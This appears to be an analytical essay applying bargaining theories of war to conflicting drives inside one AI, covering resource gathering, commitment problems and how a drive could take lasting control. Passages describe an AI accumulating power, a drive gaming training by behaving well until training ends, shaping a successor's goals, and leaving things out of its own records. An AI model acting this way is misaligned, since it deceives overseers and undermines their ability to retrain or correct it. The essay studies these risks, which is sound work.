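# Commitment problems and expected conflict among an AI's drives over shared resources

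## What are an AI's drives, and why might they agree only on gathering resources?

In bargaining theory, a commitment problem arises when a deal that would be better for everyone fails because someone will later gain by breaking it and nothing prevents that. Political scientists use the idea to explain why states go to war over things they could have divided. It may also apply inside a single AI, if training has left it with several conflicting aims. More money and computing power would serve all of these aims, but each would require spending them differently. An aim that would lose out when the resources are spent might be better served if the AI never gathered the extra resources at all.

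A *drive* is a learned tendency in an AI to bring about one kind of outcome. Suppose developers train an AI on research problems and on judges' ratings of its work. The AI might come out of training with drive A, a tendency to get research problems solved, and drive B, a tendency to win approval. The same action often serves both, since a solved problem earns a good rating. But an hour of computing time spent checking a proof nobody will read serves only A, and an hour spent polishing a presentation may serve only B. The argument treats A and B as parties with interests of their own, much as an economist treats a firm, though neither has to be conscious. "B prefers this outcome" means that the outcome contains more approval and that the behaviour B governs tends towards it.

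The *pool* is the money, computing power, influence and other general-purpose resources that all the drives can use. It grows when the AI gathers more of them. The growth factor, G, is the pool's value after growth divided by its value before, so an AI that turns 100 units into 300 has a G of 3. A *division* assigns parts of the pool to the drives, such as some units for research and others for approval. A drive has a *veto* if it can stop the AI from taking an action that the other drives favour.

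### Where conflicting drives could come from

Nobody knows what goals, if any, training will give advanced AI systems. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) sorts the possibilities into six groups: the goals in the developers' written specification, the goals the developers intended, a distorted version of either, reward itself, proxies that correlated with reward during training, and other goals. Drive B resembles the pursuit of reward, and Drive A could be a proxy.

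An experiment with a tiny neural network shows how training can produce a proxy goal. The network learned to find a piece of cheese in small mazes, and during training the cheese always lay towards the top right. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the network went past the cheese to the top-right corner. Both "get the cheese" and "go to the corner, then get the cheese" had earned full reward in training, so the reward did not favor one over the other. Kokotajlo also gives the counterargument that training might settle on the intended goals instead, since they predict reward fairly well too.

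Gathering resources could itself become a drive. AI 2027, the fictional scenario of AI development that the forecast accompanies, describes one way this could happen. At first, a model reasons case by case that information and resources would help with its assigned task. This reasoning uses computation and occasionally gets in the way, so further training gradually reduces it, but the habit of accumulating them remains without the reasoning behind it. Such a drive would favour growing the pool however much A and B stood to lose.

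Three forecasters put the chance that proxies or generally useful goals would feature prominently in one of the scenario's AI systems at 50%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that the pursuit of reward would at 50%, 5% and 20%. They describe themselves as extremely uncertain, which is consistent with how much their estimates differ. The estimates are best read as a sign that people who have thought hard about the question take mixed goals seriously.

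The scenario's later system, Agent-4, is close to the case of drives A and B. According to a footnote in AI 2027, the things its drives aim at include research, coding and mathematics problems, and impressing automated evaluators. In one of the scenario's endings, Agent-4 cannot tell which of its preferences are its real goals, so it puts off most of these questions and designs a successor to accumulate power and resources in the meantime. Its conflicting drives thus agree only on gathering power and resources. The story assumes that no drive loses by waiting, which is open to doubt, because a drive with some influence today might get less from the eventual settlement than from a smaller pool now.

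### Why different aims favour the same resources

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises this idea. An agent chooses between options, each of which makes a set of lotteries available. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes that the agent could bring about through its later choices. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals can model them as a random draw from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no set of goals, and gives zero probability to complete indifference.

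If one branch offers every lottery that the other offers and some more, the random agent is more likely than not to take it. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent takes it with probability 1. This is because, whichever lottery the agent liked best in the smaller set, the larger set contains another that shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to this stronger case, since they raise the chance of success at whatever an agent attempts. He adds that the claim idealises a good deal.

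He also proves that no ranking of options by power can cover every choice and still predict what a random agent will do. In a four-outcome version of his construction, one option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. Another lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other three should take the first option, because it avoids the dreaded outcome with certainty instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

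Two drives in one AI could differ in this way. If B is satisfied with any outcome short of a scandal, it does best to hold reserves against a few disasters, while an A that aims at one very hard proof needs computing power for an attempt that will probably fail. The case that they will agree is therefore strongest for resources that convert easily into other things, such as money.

Agents also will not necessarily pursue a resource that would help to achieve many goals, as Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. His objection is that getting a resource can set back an agent's other goals. Conflict over a shared pool is a separate obstacle. It remains even if enlarging the pool sacrifices no other goal and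 harms nobody, because resources that are useful to a drive may still leave it worse off once another drive directs them.

Tarsney's theorems do not cover that possibility, because he assumes that the agent is certain its utilities will not change and that it will go on maximising them at every later choice. Drive B cannot count on that. At the later choice A may be in charge, and then the new lotteries are open to the AI without being open to B. He does observe that power is probably at least partly rivalrous among agents who want different things and will not defer to one another. (Power in his sense is the ability to influence outcomes in general. The power of one drive against another is a narrower quantity, the chance that it would win if the drives fought now.)

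### Three pictures of an AI with mixed aims

Whether A and B are rivals at all depends on how the AI combines them. In the simplest picture the AI has one score for outcomes, a sum with fixed weights:

U = w·u_A(x) + (1 − w)·u_B(y), with x + y ≤ R

Here R is the size of the pool, x and y are the amounts that go to A and B, u_A and u_B measure how well each drive does with its amount, and w is a constant between 0 and 1. If both drives have logarithmic diminishing returns, the best division gives A the fraction w of the pool, whatever its size. With w = 0.6, A gets 60 and B gets 40 from a pool of 100, and A gets 180 and B gets 120 from a pool of 300.

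If an AI gives up nothing to enlarge its pool of resources, the best attainable U cannot fall, because the larger pool permits every division that the smaller one did. But growth can still hurt one of the drives. Suppose drive A aims only at a proof that takes 250 units of computing. With a pool of 100, the proof is out of reach and everything goes to B. With 300, an AI that puts enough weight on the proof uses 250 on it and leaves B with 50. The AI still favours growth because it decides by U, not by B's share alone. A promise from A to B would serve no purpose, because the AI uses the same weights to plan the division and later to carry it out.

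The second picture is a committee. The 2019 post *Why Subagents?* starts from an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, likes both toppings together best, and, given one of the two, keeps whichever it has. No ordinary utility function over toppings describes this agent, because it won't trade one topping for the other and yet is not indifferent between them. Its preferences also contain no cycles, so nobody can drain its money through a series of trades. A committee of two describes it exactly if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and both must consent to any change. The post extends this to all preferences without cycles, which a committee can represent if each member approves only changes that do not lower its own utility. With finitely many options, a finite committee is enough.

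If A and B sit on such a committee and start with 60 and 40 units, they approve growth that leads to 180 and 120. B vetoes growth that leads to 270 and 30, although the total is the same, because B would end up with less than it has now. If vetoes were permanent and covered every use of the pool, B could approve growth without worry, because nobody could later cut its share without its vote. But B has reason to worry if growth changes who can block what. *Why Subagents?* suggests how this could happen with the example of a financial market. Traders accept only trades that do not make them worse off, yet different traders end up rich depending on the path the market takes, and the market as a whole then holds different assets. In a comment under the post, a reader argues that only some members are strong enough to block a particular decision, and that the group looks unanimous only if one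 ignores the others. On that reading, a member could lose its veto by becoming weaker.

In the third picture, which drive acts depends on the situation. Kokotajlo calls this an if-else compromise, rather than a weighted one. His example is a firm that maximises profit but would switch to disaster relief if a disaster struck nearby. A firm with a weighted compromise would give some of its profits to relief elsewhere, or at least prepare for a disaster nearby, but this firm does neither. Similarly, A might control the AI whenever it faces a research problem, and B whenever someone is judging its work. When B takes over, it can use any resources A has left. The three forecasters gave if-else compromises probabilities of 80%, 90% and 80%, and weighted ones 40%, 90% and 80%. Each forecaster's two probabilities add up to more than 100% because an AI could show both kinds of compromise.

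Engineers have built small agents along both lines. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes "hard selection", in which exactly one module acts at each step, and "soft selection", which takes a weighted average of several modules' preferences. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), a grid-world agent had a separate module for each of several competing needs. Each module estimated how good each action would be, and the agent took the action with the highest total. It learned faster than an agent with a single network and coped better with changes to its surroundings. The paper also suggests a more complex arbitrator that would reweight the drives over time. Separate modules combined by a fixed sum still behave like the first picture, but if the weights can change, a drive could lose influence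 over future actions.

The commitment problem arises only if a later choice will serve different interests from the present one. This cannot happen if the AI's drives are combined in a fixed sum. It can happen in a committee if vetoes can weaken, and in a contest whenever control passes from one drive to another. However, a drive in a contest that governs behaviour only in its own situations might not consider what comes next. Kokotajlo points out that people who keep two sets of goals in separate compartments similarly miss easy chances to serve both, because they do not think about one while acting on the other. Such a drive would waste opportunities but not act to prevent a loss, so the argument applies only to drives that take later situations into account when steering the AI.

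### Dividing the pool, and why a division may not last

Drives that divide a pool by bargaining settle on shares that give each at least what it could get without a deal. Suppose that in an open struggle over 100 units, drive A would expect to get 50 and drive B 30, while the struggle used up the other 20. A 60-40 split is one of many that would leave both better off, and together these splits make up the bargaining range.

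However, the amount each drive could get without a deal may change as the pool grows. Suppose the pool triples to 300 units, and the new resources are mostly computing power, which helps A more than B. A can now hold out for nine-tenths. Keeping an earlier promise of 240 for A and 60 for B would leave both better off than their original 60 and 40, but once the pool has grown, A gets 270 by breaking it. Unless something binds A to the promise, such as a contract that merges the two drives into one fixed sum, B should expect 30 units from the larger pool, which is less than the 40 it has now.

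While B still has its present influence, it could block growth, which would protect its 40 units, but the two drives together would lose the other 200. Or it could fight early to try to take lasting control of the pool before its chances get worse. Blocking requires a veto or something close to one, while fighting makes sense only if B's chance of winning is good enough to justify what the fight would destroy.

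## Why would drives fight over a pool when fighting wastes it?

A fight between drives A and B would use up part of the pool, so both would do better to agree on a division. The same reasoning applies to states, yet states go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war and argues that several familiar explanations leave it unsolved. For example, war could be attractive because no world government exists to stop an attack, or because a state expects to gain more from a war than it loses, but neither explains why the two sides fail to find a settlement they would both prefer.

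Fearon wrote about governments bargaining over territory. His results apply to an AI's drives only if each drive, like those governments, can compare a deal with a fight and act on the comparison.

### The divisions that beat a fight

Let the whole pool be worth 1. Suppose A's power, meaning its probability of winning a fight, is p = 0.6, and a fight would destroy a fraction d = 0.2 of the pool. The winner takes what is left. By fighting, A can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and B can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. These add up to only 0.8 because the fight destroys the other 0.2. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that give A at least 0.48 and B at least 0.32, so A gets between 0.48 and 0.68. In general, A's share runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d, so the width of the range is d, the fraction of the pool a fight destroys.

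The range moves when power changes, but it does not get narrower. If A's power were 0.9, the range would run from 0.72 to 0.92. B could then expect only 0.08 from a fight, but would keep 0.28 by offering A just enough to prevent one. B would rather make even a very large concession than fight, as long as the concession settles the matter.

Fearon's version of the result rests on three assumptions. Each side knows there is some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so each prefers half the stakes for certain to an even chance of all or nothing. And the two sides can divide the stakes as finely as they like.

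He also sets aside two kinds of explanation that do not require rational states. Leaders may misjudge or ignore the harm a war will do, or they may start wars that mostly harm soldiers and citizens. Both have counterparts among drives. Training might have left B with a habit of interfering with A whenever A is active, however much computing time this wastes. Or a third drive might bear most of the waste. Such fights could happen without any expectation about the future, so we can learn little from them about whether such an expectation would lead a drive to fight.

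That leaves three explanations for war between rational states: private information, stakes that cannot be divided, and commitment problems.

### Private information

Two parties may fail to agree because each thinks it would win. In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100 by agreement or fight for it at a cost of $20 each. If both know that the odds are even, a fight is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain of winning, each values a fight at $80 and will accept nothing less, but no division of $100 gives both players $80.

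Fearon argues that rational parties may go on disagreeing, even though they could compare what they know, because each has an incentive to mislead the other. A state that admits its army is weak will get a worse deal, so claims of strength are hard to believe, and a state may have to risk war to show that it means what it says.

Drives in one AI may have less private information than states do. If A and B draw on the same stored knowledge, they know the same things about the outside world, and rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same probabilities. If the AI doesn't know which drive would win, both drives share that uncertainty, so it isn't private information and they can still bargain from a common estimate.

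However, the drives may not share all their information. The grid-world agent with a module for each need estimated every action's value separately in each module, and separate estimates can conflict. A might also act only when the AI faces a research problem, so that nothing reveals how strongly it would resist B until such a problem comes up. Fearon also notes that military analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war is too complicated for them to work out. He excludes this from his rationalist explanations, but it could easily happen between imperfect learned systems. To mislead another drive on purpose, a drive would also need some influence over what the other learns about it.

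Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argues that private information is a poor explanation for long conflicts. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, by which time both sides had usually seen plenty of each other's abilities and tactics. He also cites Britain in 1939. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, the British government became more certain of what Hitler wanted, which made it more willing to fight to stop him from getting it. If uncertainty had been the whole problem, better information should have made a settlement easier.

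The same would apply to an AI that runs for a long time. Its drives would have many chances to learn how strong the others are, so disagreements about power would tend to shrink. But a commitment problem can remain even when every drive knows exactly how strong the others are and will be.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

Fearon accepts that a stake that can't be divided could explain a war in principle, but doubts that this often happens. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, was set off by a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold. Even with such stakes, parties can usually pay each other or give way on other issues, and if that fails they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid wars among themselves.

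Drives could face such a choice if the AI were designing a successor that would have only one final goal. Suppose again that A would win a fight with probability 0.6 and the fight would destroy a fifth of the value at stake. Fighting is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. But the AI could use a random number to let A choose the goal with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. This lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both prefer it to a fight.

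If B loses the draw, it gets nothing by accepting the result but can still expect 0.32 from a fight. It therefore has a reason to break the agreement, and A, foreseeing this, has little reason to agree to the lottery. Powell concludes that indivisible stakes are themselves a commitment problem. He compares the lottery with arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but is useless if the loser can go to court afterwards.

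The same argument covers drives that like to gamble. Suppose the pool holds 300 units and drive A aims only at a proof that takes 250, so half the pool is useless to it. If each drive has an even chance of winning a fight, and fighting destroys a tenth of the pool, the winner gets 270 units. A fight then gives A a 50% chance of the proof and gives B 135 units on average. No division of the pool is better for both drives than a fight, since A needs at least 250 units and that leaves B with at most 50. But a lottery for the whole pool in which A wins with probability 0.52 gives A a 52% chance of the proof and gives B 144 units on average. Both drives do better with this lottery than with a fight, and the difficulty is making the loser accept the result.

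That leaves private information and commitment problems as explanations. An AI can easily draw lots or divide computing time by the minute, but it is harder to know whether its drives would abide by the outcome, especially if their power is going to change.

### How much can a rising drive promise?

Fearon argues, against a common view, that expecting to be weaker later is not enough to explain why a declining state attacks. The rising state does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so it should be willing to offer concessions, now and in the future, that make an attack pointless. To explain a war, one also needs a reason why the rising state cannot offer enough.

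Powell's derivation shows when this happens. It applies to parties that share a stream of benefits under four conditions:

- They cannot commit themselves to future divisions.
- Each can use power to lock in an expected share of the stream.
- Using power destroys some of the stream.
- The amounts that the parties can lock in change over time.

Suppose that the pool yields one unit of value in each period, such as a month of computing time, and that its size does not change. (A growing pool raises further questions.) Both drives value a unit in the next period at δ times a unit now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. A patient drive has a δ close to 1. The whole stream is worth

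V = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

which is 10 when δ is 0.9. A fight gives the winner the whole stream for good, minus the fraction d that the fight destroys. If A's power in period t is p, the drives can secure the following amounts by fighting in that period:

M_A(t) = p(1 − d)V

M_B(t) = (1 − p)(1 − d)V

A's power will rise to p + Δ in the next period and then stay there, so A is the rising drive and B the declining one. To stop B from fighting now, A must offer it at least M_B(t).

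A can give up everything the pool yields in the current period, which is worth 1. Its promises about later periods are worth less. From the next period on, A can secure M_A(t+1) by fighting, so B should not believe any promise that would leave A with less than that. At most, then, B can expect to receive V − M_A(t+1) from the next period on, and it discounts this amount by δ. The most that A can credibly offer today is

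1 + δ[V − M_A(t+1)]

B fights if M_B(t) is larger than this. Because 1 + δV equals V, B fights if

M_B(t) > V − δM_A(t+1)

Subtracting M_A(t) from both sides and rearranging gives Powell's *inefficiency condition*:

δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

The left side is the increase in what A can secure by fighting, after discounting. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is the whole stream minus what the two drives can secure on their own. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than this surplus.

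Inserting the formulas for M_A and M_B and letting δ approach 1 turns the condition into

Δ(1 − d) > d

This is the same as Δ > d/(1 − d). If a fight destroys a tenth of the pool, a shift in power of more than about 0.11 is enough to make patient drives fight. If it destroys a fifth, the shift must be more than 0.25.

Suppose the drives are patient, d is 0.1, and A's power will rise from 0.5 to 0.7. B can secure 0.45 of the pool by fighting now. If it waits, A will be able to secure 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, leaving B with at most 0.37. So B fights, and each drive gets 0.45 on average, although an even split would have given each of them 0.5. A would be willing to promise B half of the pool forever, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once its power had risen. If A's power were going to rise only to 0.6, A would be able to secure 0.54, leaving B with at most 0.46, which is slightly more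 than B would get by fighting.

Patience matters because A can give B at most the current period's computing time in advance. If δ is 0.9, B can secure 4.5 units by fighting, while A can credibly offer only 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 6.3) = 4.33, so B still fights. If δ is 0.8, the whole stream is worth only 5 units. B can then secure 2.25 units by fighting, and A can credibly offer 1 + 0.8 × (5 − 3.15) = 2.48. Handing over the current period's computing time is now enough to prevent a fight, because B cares less about later periods.

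The formula also shows that this mechanism cannot guarantee a fight if fighting would destroy too much of the pool. A's power cannot rise above 1, so if it is 0.6 today, the largest possible shift is 0.4, and the condition can hold only if a fight would destroy less than about 29% of the pool. If a fight would destroy half the pool or more, no shift is large enough, whatever A's power is today.

However, these limits assume that a peaceful settlement gives B everything beyond what A could secure by fighting, including all the savings from not fighting. Suppose instead that A will be able to make take-it-or-leave-it offers once it is strong. In the example, A would offer B only what B could then get from a fight, which is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and keep 0.73 for itself. B would have even more reason to fight now. If both drives are patient and A will take all the savings later, any permanent shift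 in A's favour gives B a reason to fight. The inefficiency condition is therefore sufficient for a fight but not necessary.

Powell's earlier paper, *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), used the same idea to connect models of coups, long civil wars and wars between states. It also gave a general proof about equilibria, which are sets of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Every equilibrium involves waste if every waste-free course of events passes through a point where the condition holds. Better negotiation would not help, because the limit comes from what a party can secure for itself by force.

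Powell's four conditions cannot all hold if the AI combines its drives in a fixed sum, or if the drives have permanent vetoes over every use of the pool. Even if vetoes can weaken or control of the AI can pass from one drive to another, the conditions also require some act that can lock in control. B would gain very little from a victory that lasted only until A next took control of the AI.

### Slow shifts in power

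*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) finds that a slow shift in power can also cause a war if it goes on for long enough, and that the war may come only after a delay. Powell's condition suggests that only sudden changes are dangerous because it compares one period with the next, whereas Krainin analyses shifts over any number of periods.

Extending the calculation above over several periods shows how this can happen. Suppose that A's power is p₀ now and will be pₙ after n periods. Even if B took everything in the meantime, A could secure pₙ(1 − d)V from that point on. No peaceful arrangement can satisfy both drives if

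(1 − d)(δⁿpₙ − p₀) > d

If the drives are very patient, δⁿ is close to 1 and only the total shift in power matters. Suppose A's power rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in five steps of 0.04, and a fight would destroy a tenth of the pool. Each step is far below the threshold of 0.11, but the total of 0.2 is well above it. With a δ of 0.99, B can secure 63 units by fighting now. If it waits, it can get at most 4.9 units from the first five periods and 52.3 after that, about 57 in total. With a δ of 0.9, the five periods in which B controls the whole pool make up a much larger share of the total value, so B does better to wait.

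If B's decline is still some way off, B may cooperate until just before it happens and then fight. Suppose that δ is 0.9, that a fight destroys a tenth of the pool, and that A's power stays at 0.3 for a while before jumping to 0.6. In the last period before the jump, B can get 6.3 units by fighting and A can credibly offer at most 5.14, so B fights. Both drives prefer not to fight earlier, because a fight destroys a tenth of everything the pool yields from then on, so each period of waiting saves a tenth of a unit that they can share.

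So a long period of cooperation between an AI's drives is weak evidence that they will keep cooperating. How far ahead a drive's influence on behaviour extends also matters, because a drive that takes only the next few steps into account would not respond to a gradual loss of power over thousands of steps.

### Advantages from attacking first

A commitment problem can also arise when neither side's power is growing, if attacking first gives an advantage. Suppose A wins with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if B does. Attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by f relative to having no first-strike advantage, and by 2f relative to being attacked.

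A prefers a share x to attacking if x is at least (p + f)(1 − d). B prefers the remaining 1 − x to attacking if it is at least (1 − p + f)(1 − d). The two minimum shares add up to (1 + 2f)(1 − d), and no division can satisfy both drives if this is more than 1. That is the case when

2f(1 − d) > d

Suppose p is 0.5, f is 0.1 and d is 0.1, so a fight destroys a tenth of the pool. Whichever drive attacks first wins with probability 0.6 and can expect 0.54 of the pool. Both drives would need at least 0.54 to prefer peace, and no division can give them both that much. If a fight destroyed a fifth of the pool instead, each would need only 0.48, and any division between 48-52 and 52-48 would be stable. With d at 0.1, an f of about 0.056 is enough to make every division unstable.

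Both drives would still do better with an even split than with a fight, which would give each 0.45 on average if they were equally likely to strike first. They cannot reach that split because neither can commit to not attacking. Powell points out that this problem also involves a shift in power. When B chooses to keep talking, it passes the chance to attack first to A. A's probability of winning then rises from p − f to p + f, a shift of 2f. Substituting 2f for Δ in the earlier formula gives the first-strike condition.

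Among drives, such an advantage is most likely if the drive currently controlling the AI could do something lasting before the others can respond. This would be a problem even if the pool never grew and each drive's general influence stayed the same.

### Concessions that change power

In the examples so far, A's power changes for reasons unrelated to the deal. But if a drive's power depends on how much of the pool it controls, every concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. B might then fight rather than give up anything.

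Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that this is often wrong. In his model, two states bargain over territory. In each period, one state demands a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The odds of winning depend on how much territory each state held in the previous period. There is no war if these odds change smoothly with territory, the states can divide it finely, and neither likes gambling. The state making the demands takes territory in slices, each just small enough that the other is no worse off accepting than fighting. It has no reason to demand more, since that would start a war and waste some of what it can get peacefully.

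In the simplest case, each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and a state values territory in proportion to its size. Each slice is then c(1 − δ)², where c is the second state's cost of war, measured in units of what all the territory yields in one period. Now suppose drives A and B share a pool equally at first, and A makes the demands. If c is 1 and δ is 0.9, A takes another 1% of the pool each period, and B has nothing after 50 periods. If δ is 0.99, each slice is only 0.01% and the process takes 5,000 periods. B ends up with nothing in both cases, but judged from the start, it does no worse than if it had fought at once.

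Whether one side ends up with everything depends on how much power each slice brings. If a small increase in territory greatly improves the odds of winning, the state that starts larger ends up with all or nearly all of the territory. If it improves the odds only a little, the states approach a stable division from almost any starting point. Suppose that an extra 10% of the pool raises A's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, that the chances are even when the shares are equal, that c is 0.5 and that δ is 0.9. The drives then settle on 60% for A and 40% for B, with A getting more than half because it makes the demands.

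War becomes possible if a small concession can sharply change the odds of winning. In Fearon's example, a mountain range or a river separates two states, and taking a little land on the far side may give one of them a large military advantage. The other state knows that much larger demands will follow if it gives up that land, so it may prefer to fight first. Among an AI's drives, control over how developers retrain the AI might resemble that land, if a drive could use it to weaken its rivals. An hour of computing time would be more like an ordinary strip of land, which shifts the odds only slightly.

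In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump in one state's power can lead to war when the states are patient. Powell shows that this result depends on which state gets the value saved by avoiding war. If the state about to gain power makes the demands, it takes all of that value, and a jump of any size can be enough to cause war. If the other state makes the demands, it gets the saved value and so has something to lose by fighting. The jump must then be larger than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the value that war destroys. This threshold is again about 0.11 when d is 0.1.

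Fearon's result also suggests a solution for a rising drive. If A is about to gain power because it controls more computing hardware, it could give B some of that hardware now. The transfer would reduce the shift in power, so B would not have to rely on a promise about what A will do later. This works if the source of A's power can be transferred in small amounts, but not if only A can use it, as with skill at research.

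### The cost of staying on guard

Deterring an attack may also use up resources, but the models above count only the losses from fighting. Powell describes a mechanism in which two states must keep spending on their armies to prevent an attack, while a victor could stop spending. He cites a 1953 letter by President Eisenhower, written before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter an attack, but he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive it to war or to some form of dictatorship.

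When two states are very patient, at least one prefers war if it would destroy a smaller fraction of resources than the two together spend on deterrence each period. If secretly arming for an attack would improve the odds of winning, war becomes attractive even when it would destroy somewhat more.

Suppose that A and B each have half of the pool and an even chance of winning a fight, and that each uses 6% of the whole pool to guard against the other. Each has 44% left for its own aims. A fight that destroyed a tenth of the pool would give each drive an expected 45%, because the winner would no longer need to guard anything. Both would therefore prefer to fight, though neither expects to become weaker. They would do even better if both stopped guarding and kept 50% each, but each would need assurance that the other would not take advantage. If guarding uses almost none of the pool, this mechanism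 gives them no reason to fight.

### Factions inside one party

One of Powell's models is closer to the case of drives in a single AI, because the commitment problem lies inside one of the parties. A state with two factions is in a dispute with another state. The faction in power decides whether to accept a settlement or go to war. It must leave the other faction some minimum share of the state's resources, and it may later lose power. If winning a war would improve the ruling faction's chances of staying in power, it may choose war even though a settlement would be better for the state as a whole.

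Suppose an AI is disputing some computing resources with a rival AI, and any resources it gets will go into its pool. Drive A currently controls the AI's decisions. Whichever drive is in control must leave the other a fifth of the pool and can use the rest. The AI would have a 50% chance of winning a conflict, and the conflict would destroy a tenth of the disputed resources. A has a 50% chance of staying in control after a peaceful settlement, but a 90% chance after a victory.

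The AI as a whole can expect to get 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the disputed resources by fighting, and so can its rival. Any settlement that gives the AI between 0.45 and 0.55 would be better for both. But A would get only half of a peaceful settlement on average, since it would be equally likely to get four-fifths or one-fifth. After a victory, its average share would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Fighting is worth 0.45 × 0.74 = 0.333 to A, so it will accept a settlement only if the AI gets at least two-thirds of the resources. The rival will not offer more than 0.55, so A chooses the conflict.

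B could prevent this by promising A a larger share if control passes to B. But nothing would make B keep the promise once it was in control, so A has no reason to rely on it. An AI whose drives cannot trust one another could therefore be more willing to enter wasteful conflicts with outsiders, and its drives could be more likely to fight over what it already has.

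## What would power and fighting between drives consist of?

Unlike a state, which has an army, a drive has nothing of its own to fight with. It can only influence what the AI does, so an attack by drive A on drive B would have to be something the AI does, such as spending money or writing instructions for a later version of the AI. The next drive in control could reverse most of these actions, so only an attempt to take lasting control of the shared resources counts as fighting.

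### What one drive could do to another

An AI's future behaviour depends on its later training, the goals of any successor, the information it keeps and the resources it has not yet committed. A drive could try to influence any of these.

Training strengthens the tendencies that lead to rewarded behaviour. If A governs the AI while developers are collecting material for the next round of training, A will probably come out of that round stronger. It might achieve this just by behaving well by the developers' standards, without tampering with anything. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes a similar system, which does well by its training objective only so that the training process keeps it, while looking for signs that training is over and it can stop pretending.

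While A behaves as the developers wish, it gives up time it could have spent on its own aim. Retraining can also damage skills that every drive relies on. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, a language model of the kind behind chatbots, before and after training it on narrow sets of examples. The original model solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. Its score fell to 78% after training on computer code with hidden security flaws, and to 74% after training on answers that exploit a stated metric instead of doing the work. Training on politically slanted answers to economics questions left it at 94% or 95%. Researchers chose these examples, and school mathematics is only one skill, but the results suggest that changing a model's tendencies can leave its abilities almost intact or damage them considerably.

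An AI that helps to build the next AI could pass on the aims of whichever drive is in control. This would be a more complete victory, because the successor might not contain the losing drive at all. But the attempt could go wrong, and Demski and Garrabrant consider it an unsolved problem to build a successor that reliably pursues one's goals. Suppose one attempt in five produces a successor that serves neither A nor B. On average, the drives then lose as much as they would in a fight that destroys a fifth of the pool, so d is 0.2.

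An AI working on a long task also has to choose what to record, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If A controls the note-taking, it might leave out that the AI had promised someone a presentation. Records can change what an AI does. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), AI agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Recent agents kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had drifted away from the goal, they often drifted too and did not correct their course. The researchers supplied these records, so no drive was using them against another. Leaving something out of the notes takes very little effort, and the only loss is whatever use both drives might have made of the missing information. It also brings little security, because the AI could learn the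 same thing again. A drive could prepare for a fight by leaving things out, but it probably couldn't win one that way.

No later drive can redirect resources that the AI has already spent. B could use its 40 units to pay in advance for services that only help to win approval. If those services turn out to be worth 32 units to B, because better uses come up later, B has given up a fifth of its share's value for security. This is lock-in without fighting, since B has taken nothing from A. It would be fighting if B committed A's 60 units in the same way. The more easily a resource converts into other things, the more flexibility B gives up by committing it.

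All of these moves would cost more if developers noticed them, since they might retrain the AI or shut it down.

### How to measure a drive's power

If both drives start fighting in each of 1,000 copies of the AI made at the same moment, and A ends up with lasting control of the pool in 600 of them, A's power is 0.6.

A drive can be powerful even if it rarely controls the AI. Suppose drive A governs 900 of every 1,000 working hours, and drive B governs the other 100, when the AI discusses its next round of training with developers. If those discussions offer the only chance to make a lasting change, B has more power than A.

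A simple model shows how this works. Let q be the probability that the first chance to take lasting control comes up during research, and 1 − q the probability that it comes up while someone is judging the AI's work. If A would win with probability a during research and with probability b in front of a judge, its power is

p = qa + (1 − q)b

Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.1. If both kinds of situation are equally likely to bring the first chance, A's power is 0.5. If growth leads to much more unsupervised research and raises q to 0.8, A's power rises to 0.74. By the inefficiency condition, this shift of 0.24 guarantees a fight between patient drives if fighting would destroy a tenth of the pool, but not if it would destroy a fifth.

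### Why growth could shift power

Different situations may activate some of a richer AI's drives more than others. Language models seem to weigh values differently depending on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between two outcomes at a time while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task specified. The 50 outcomes included preventing a death in a particular part of the world, receiving money, and stopping a change to the AI's own values. Each model made 122,500 choices.

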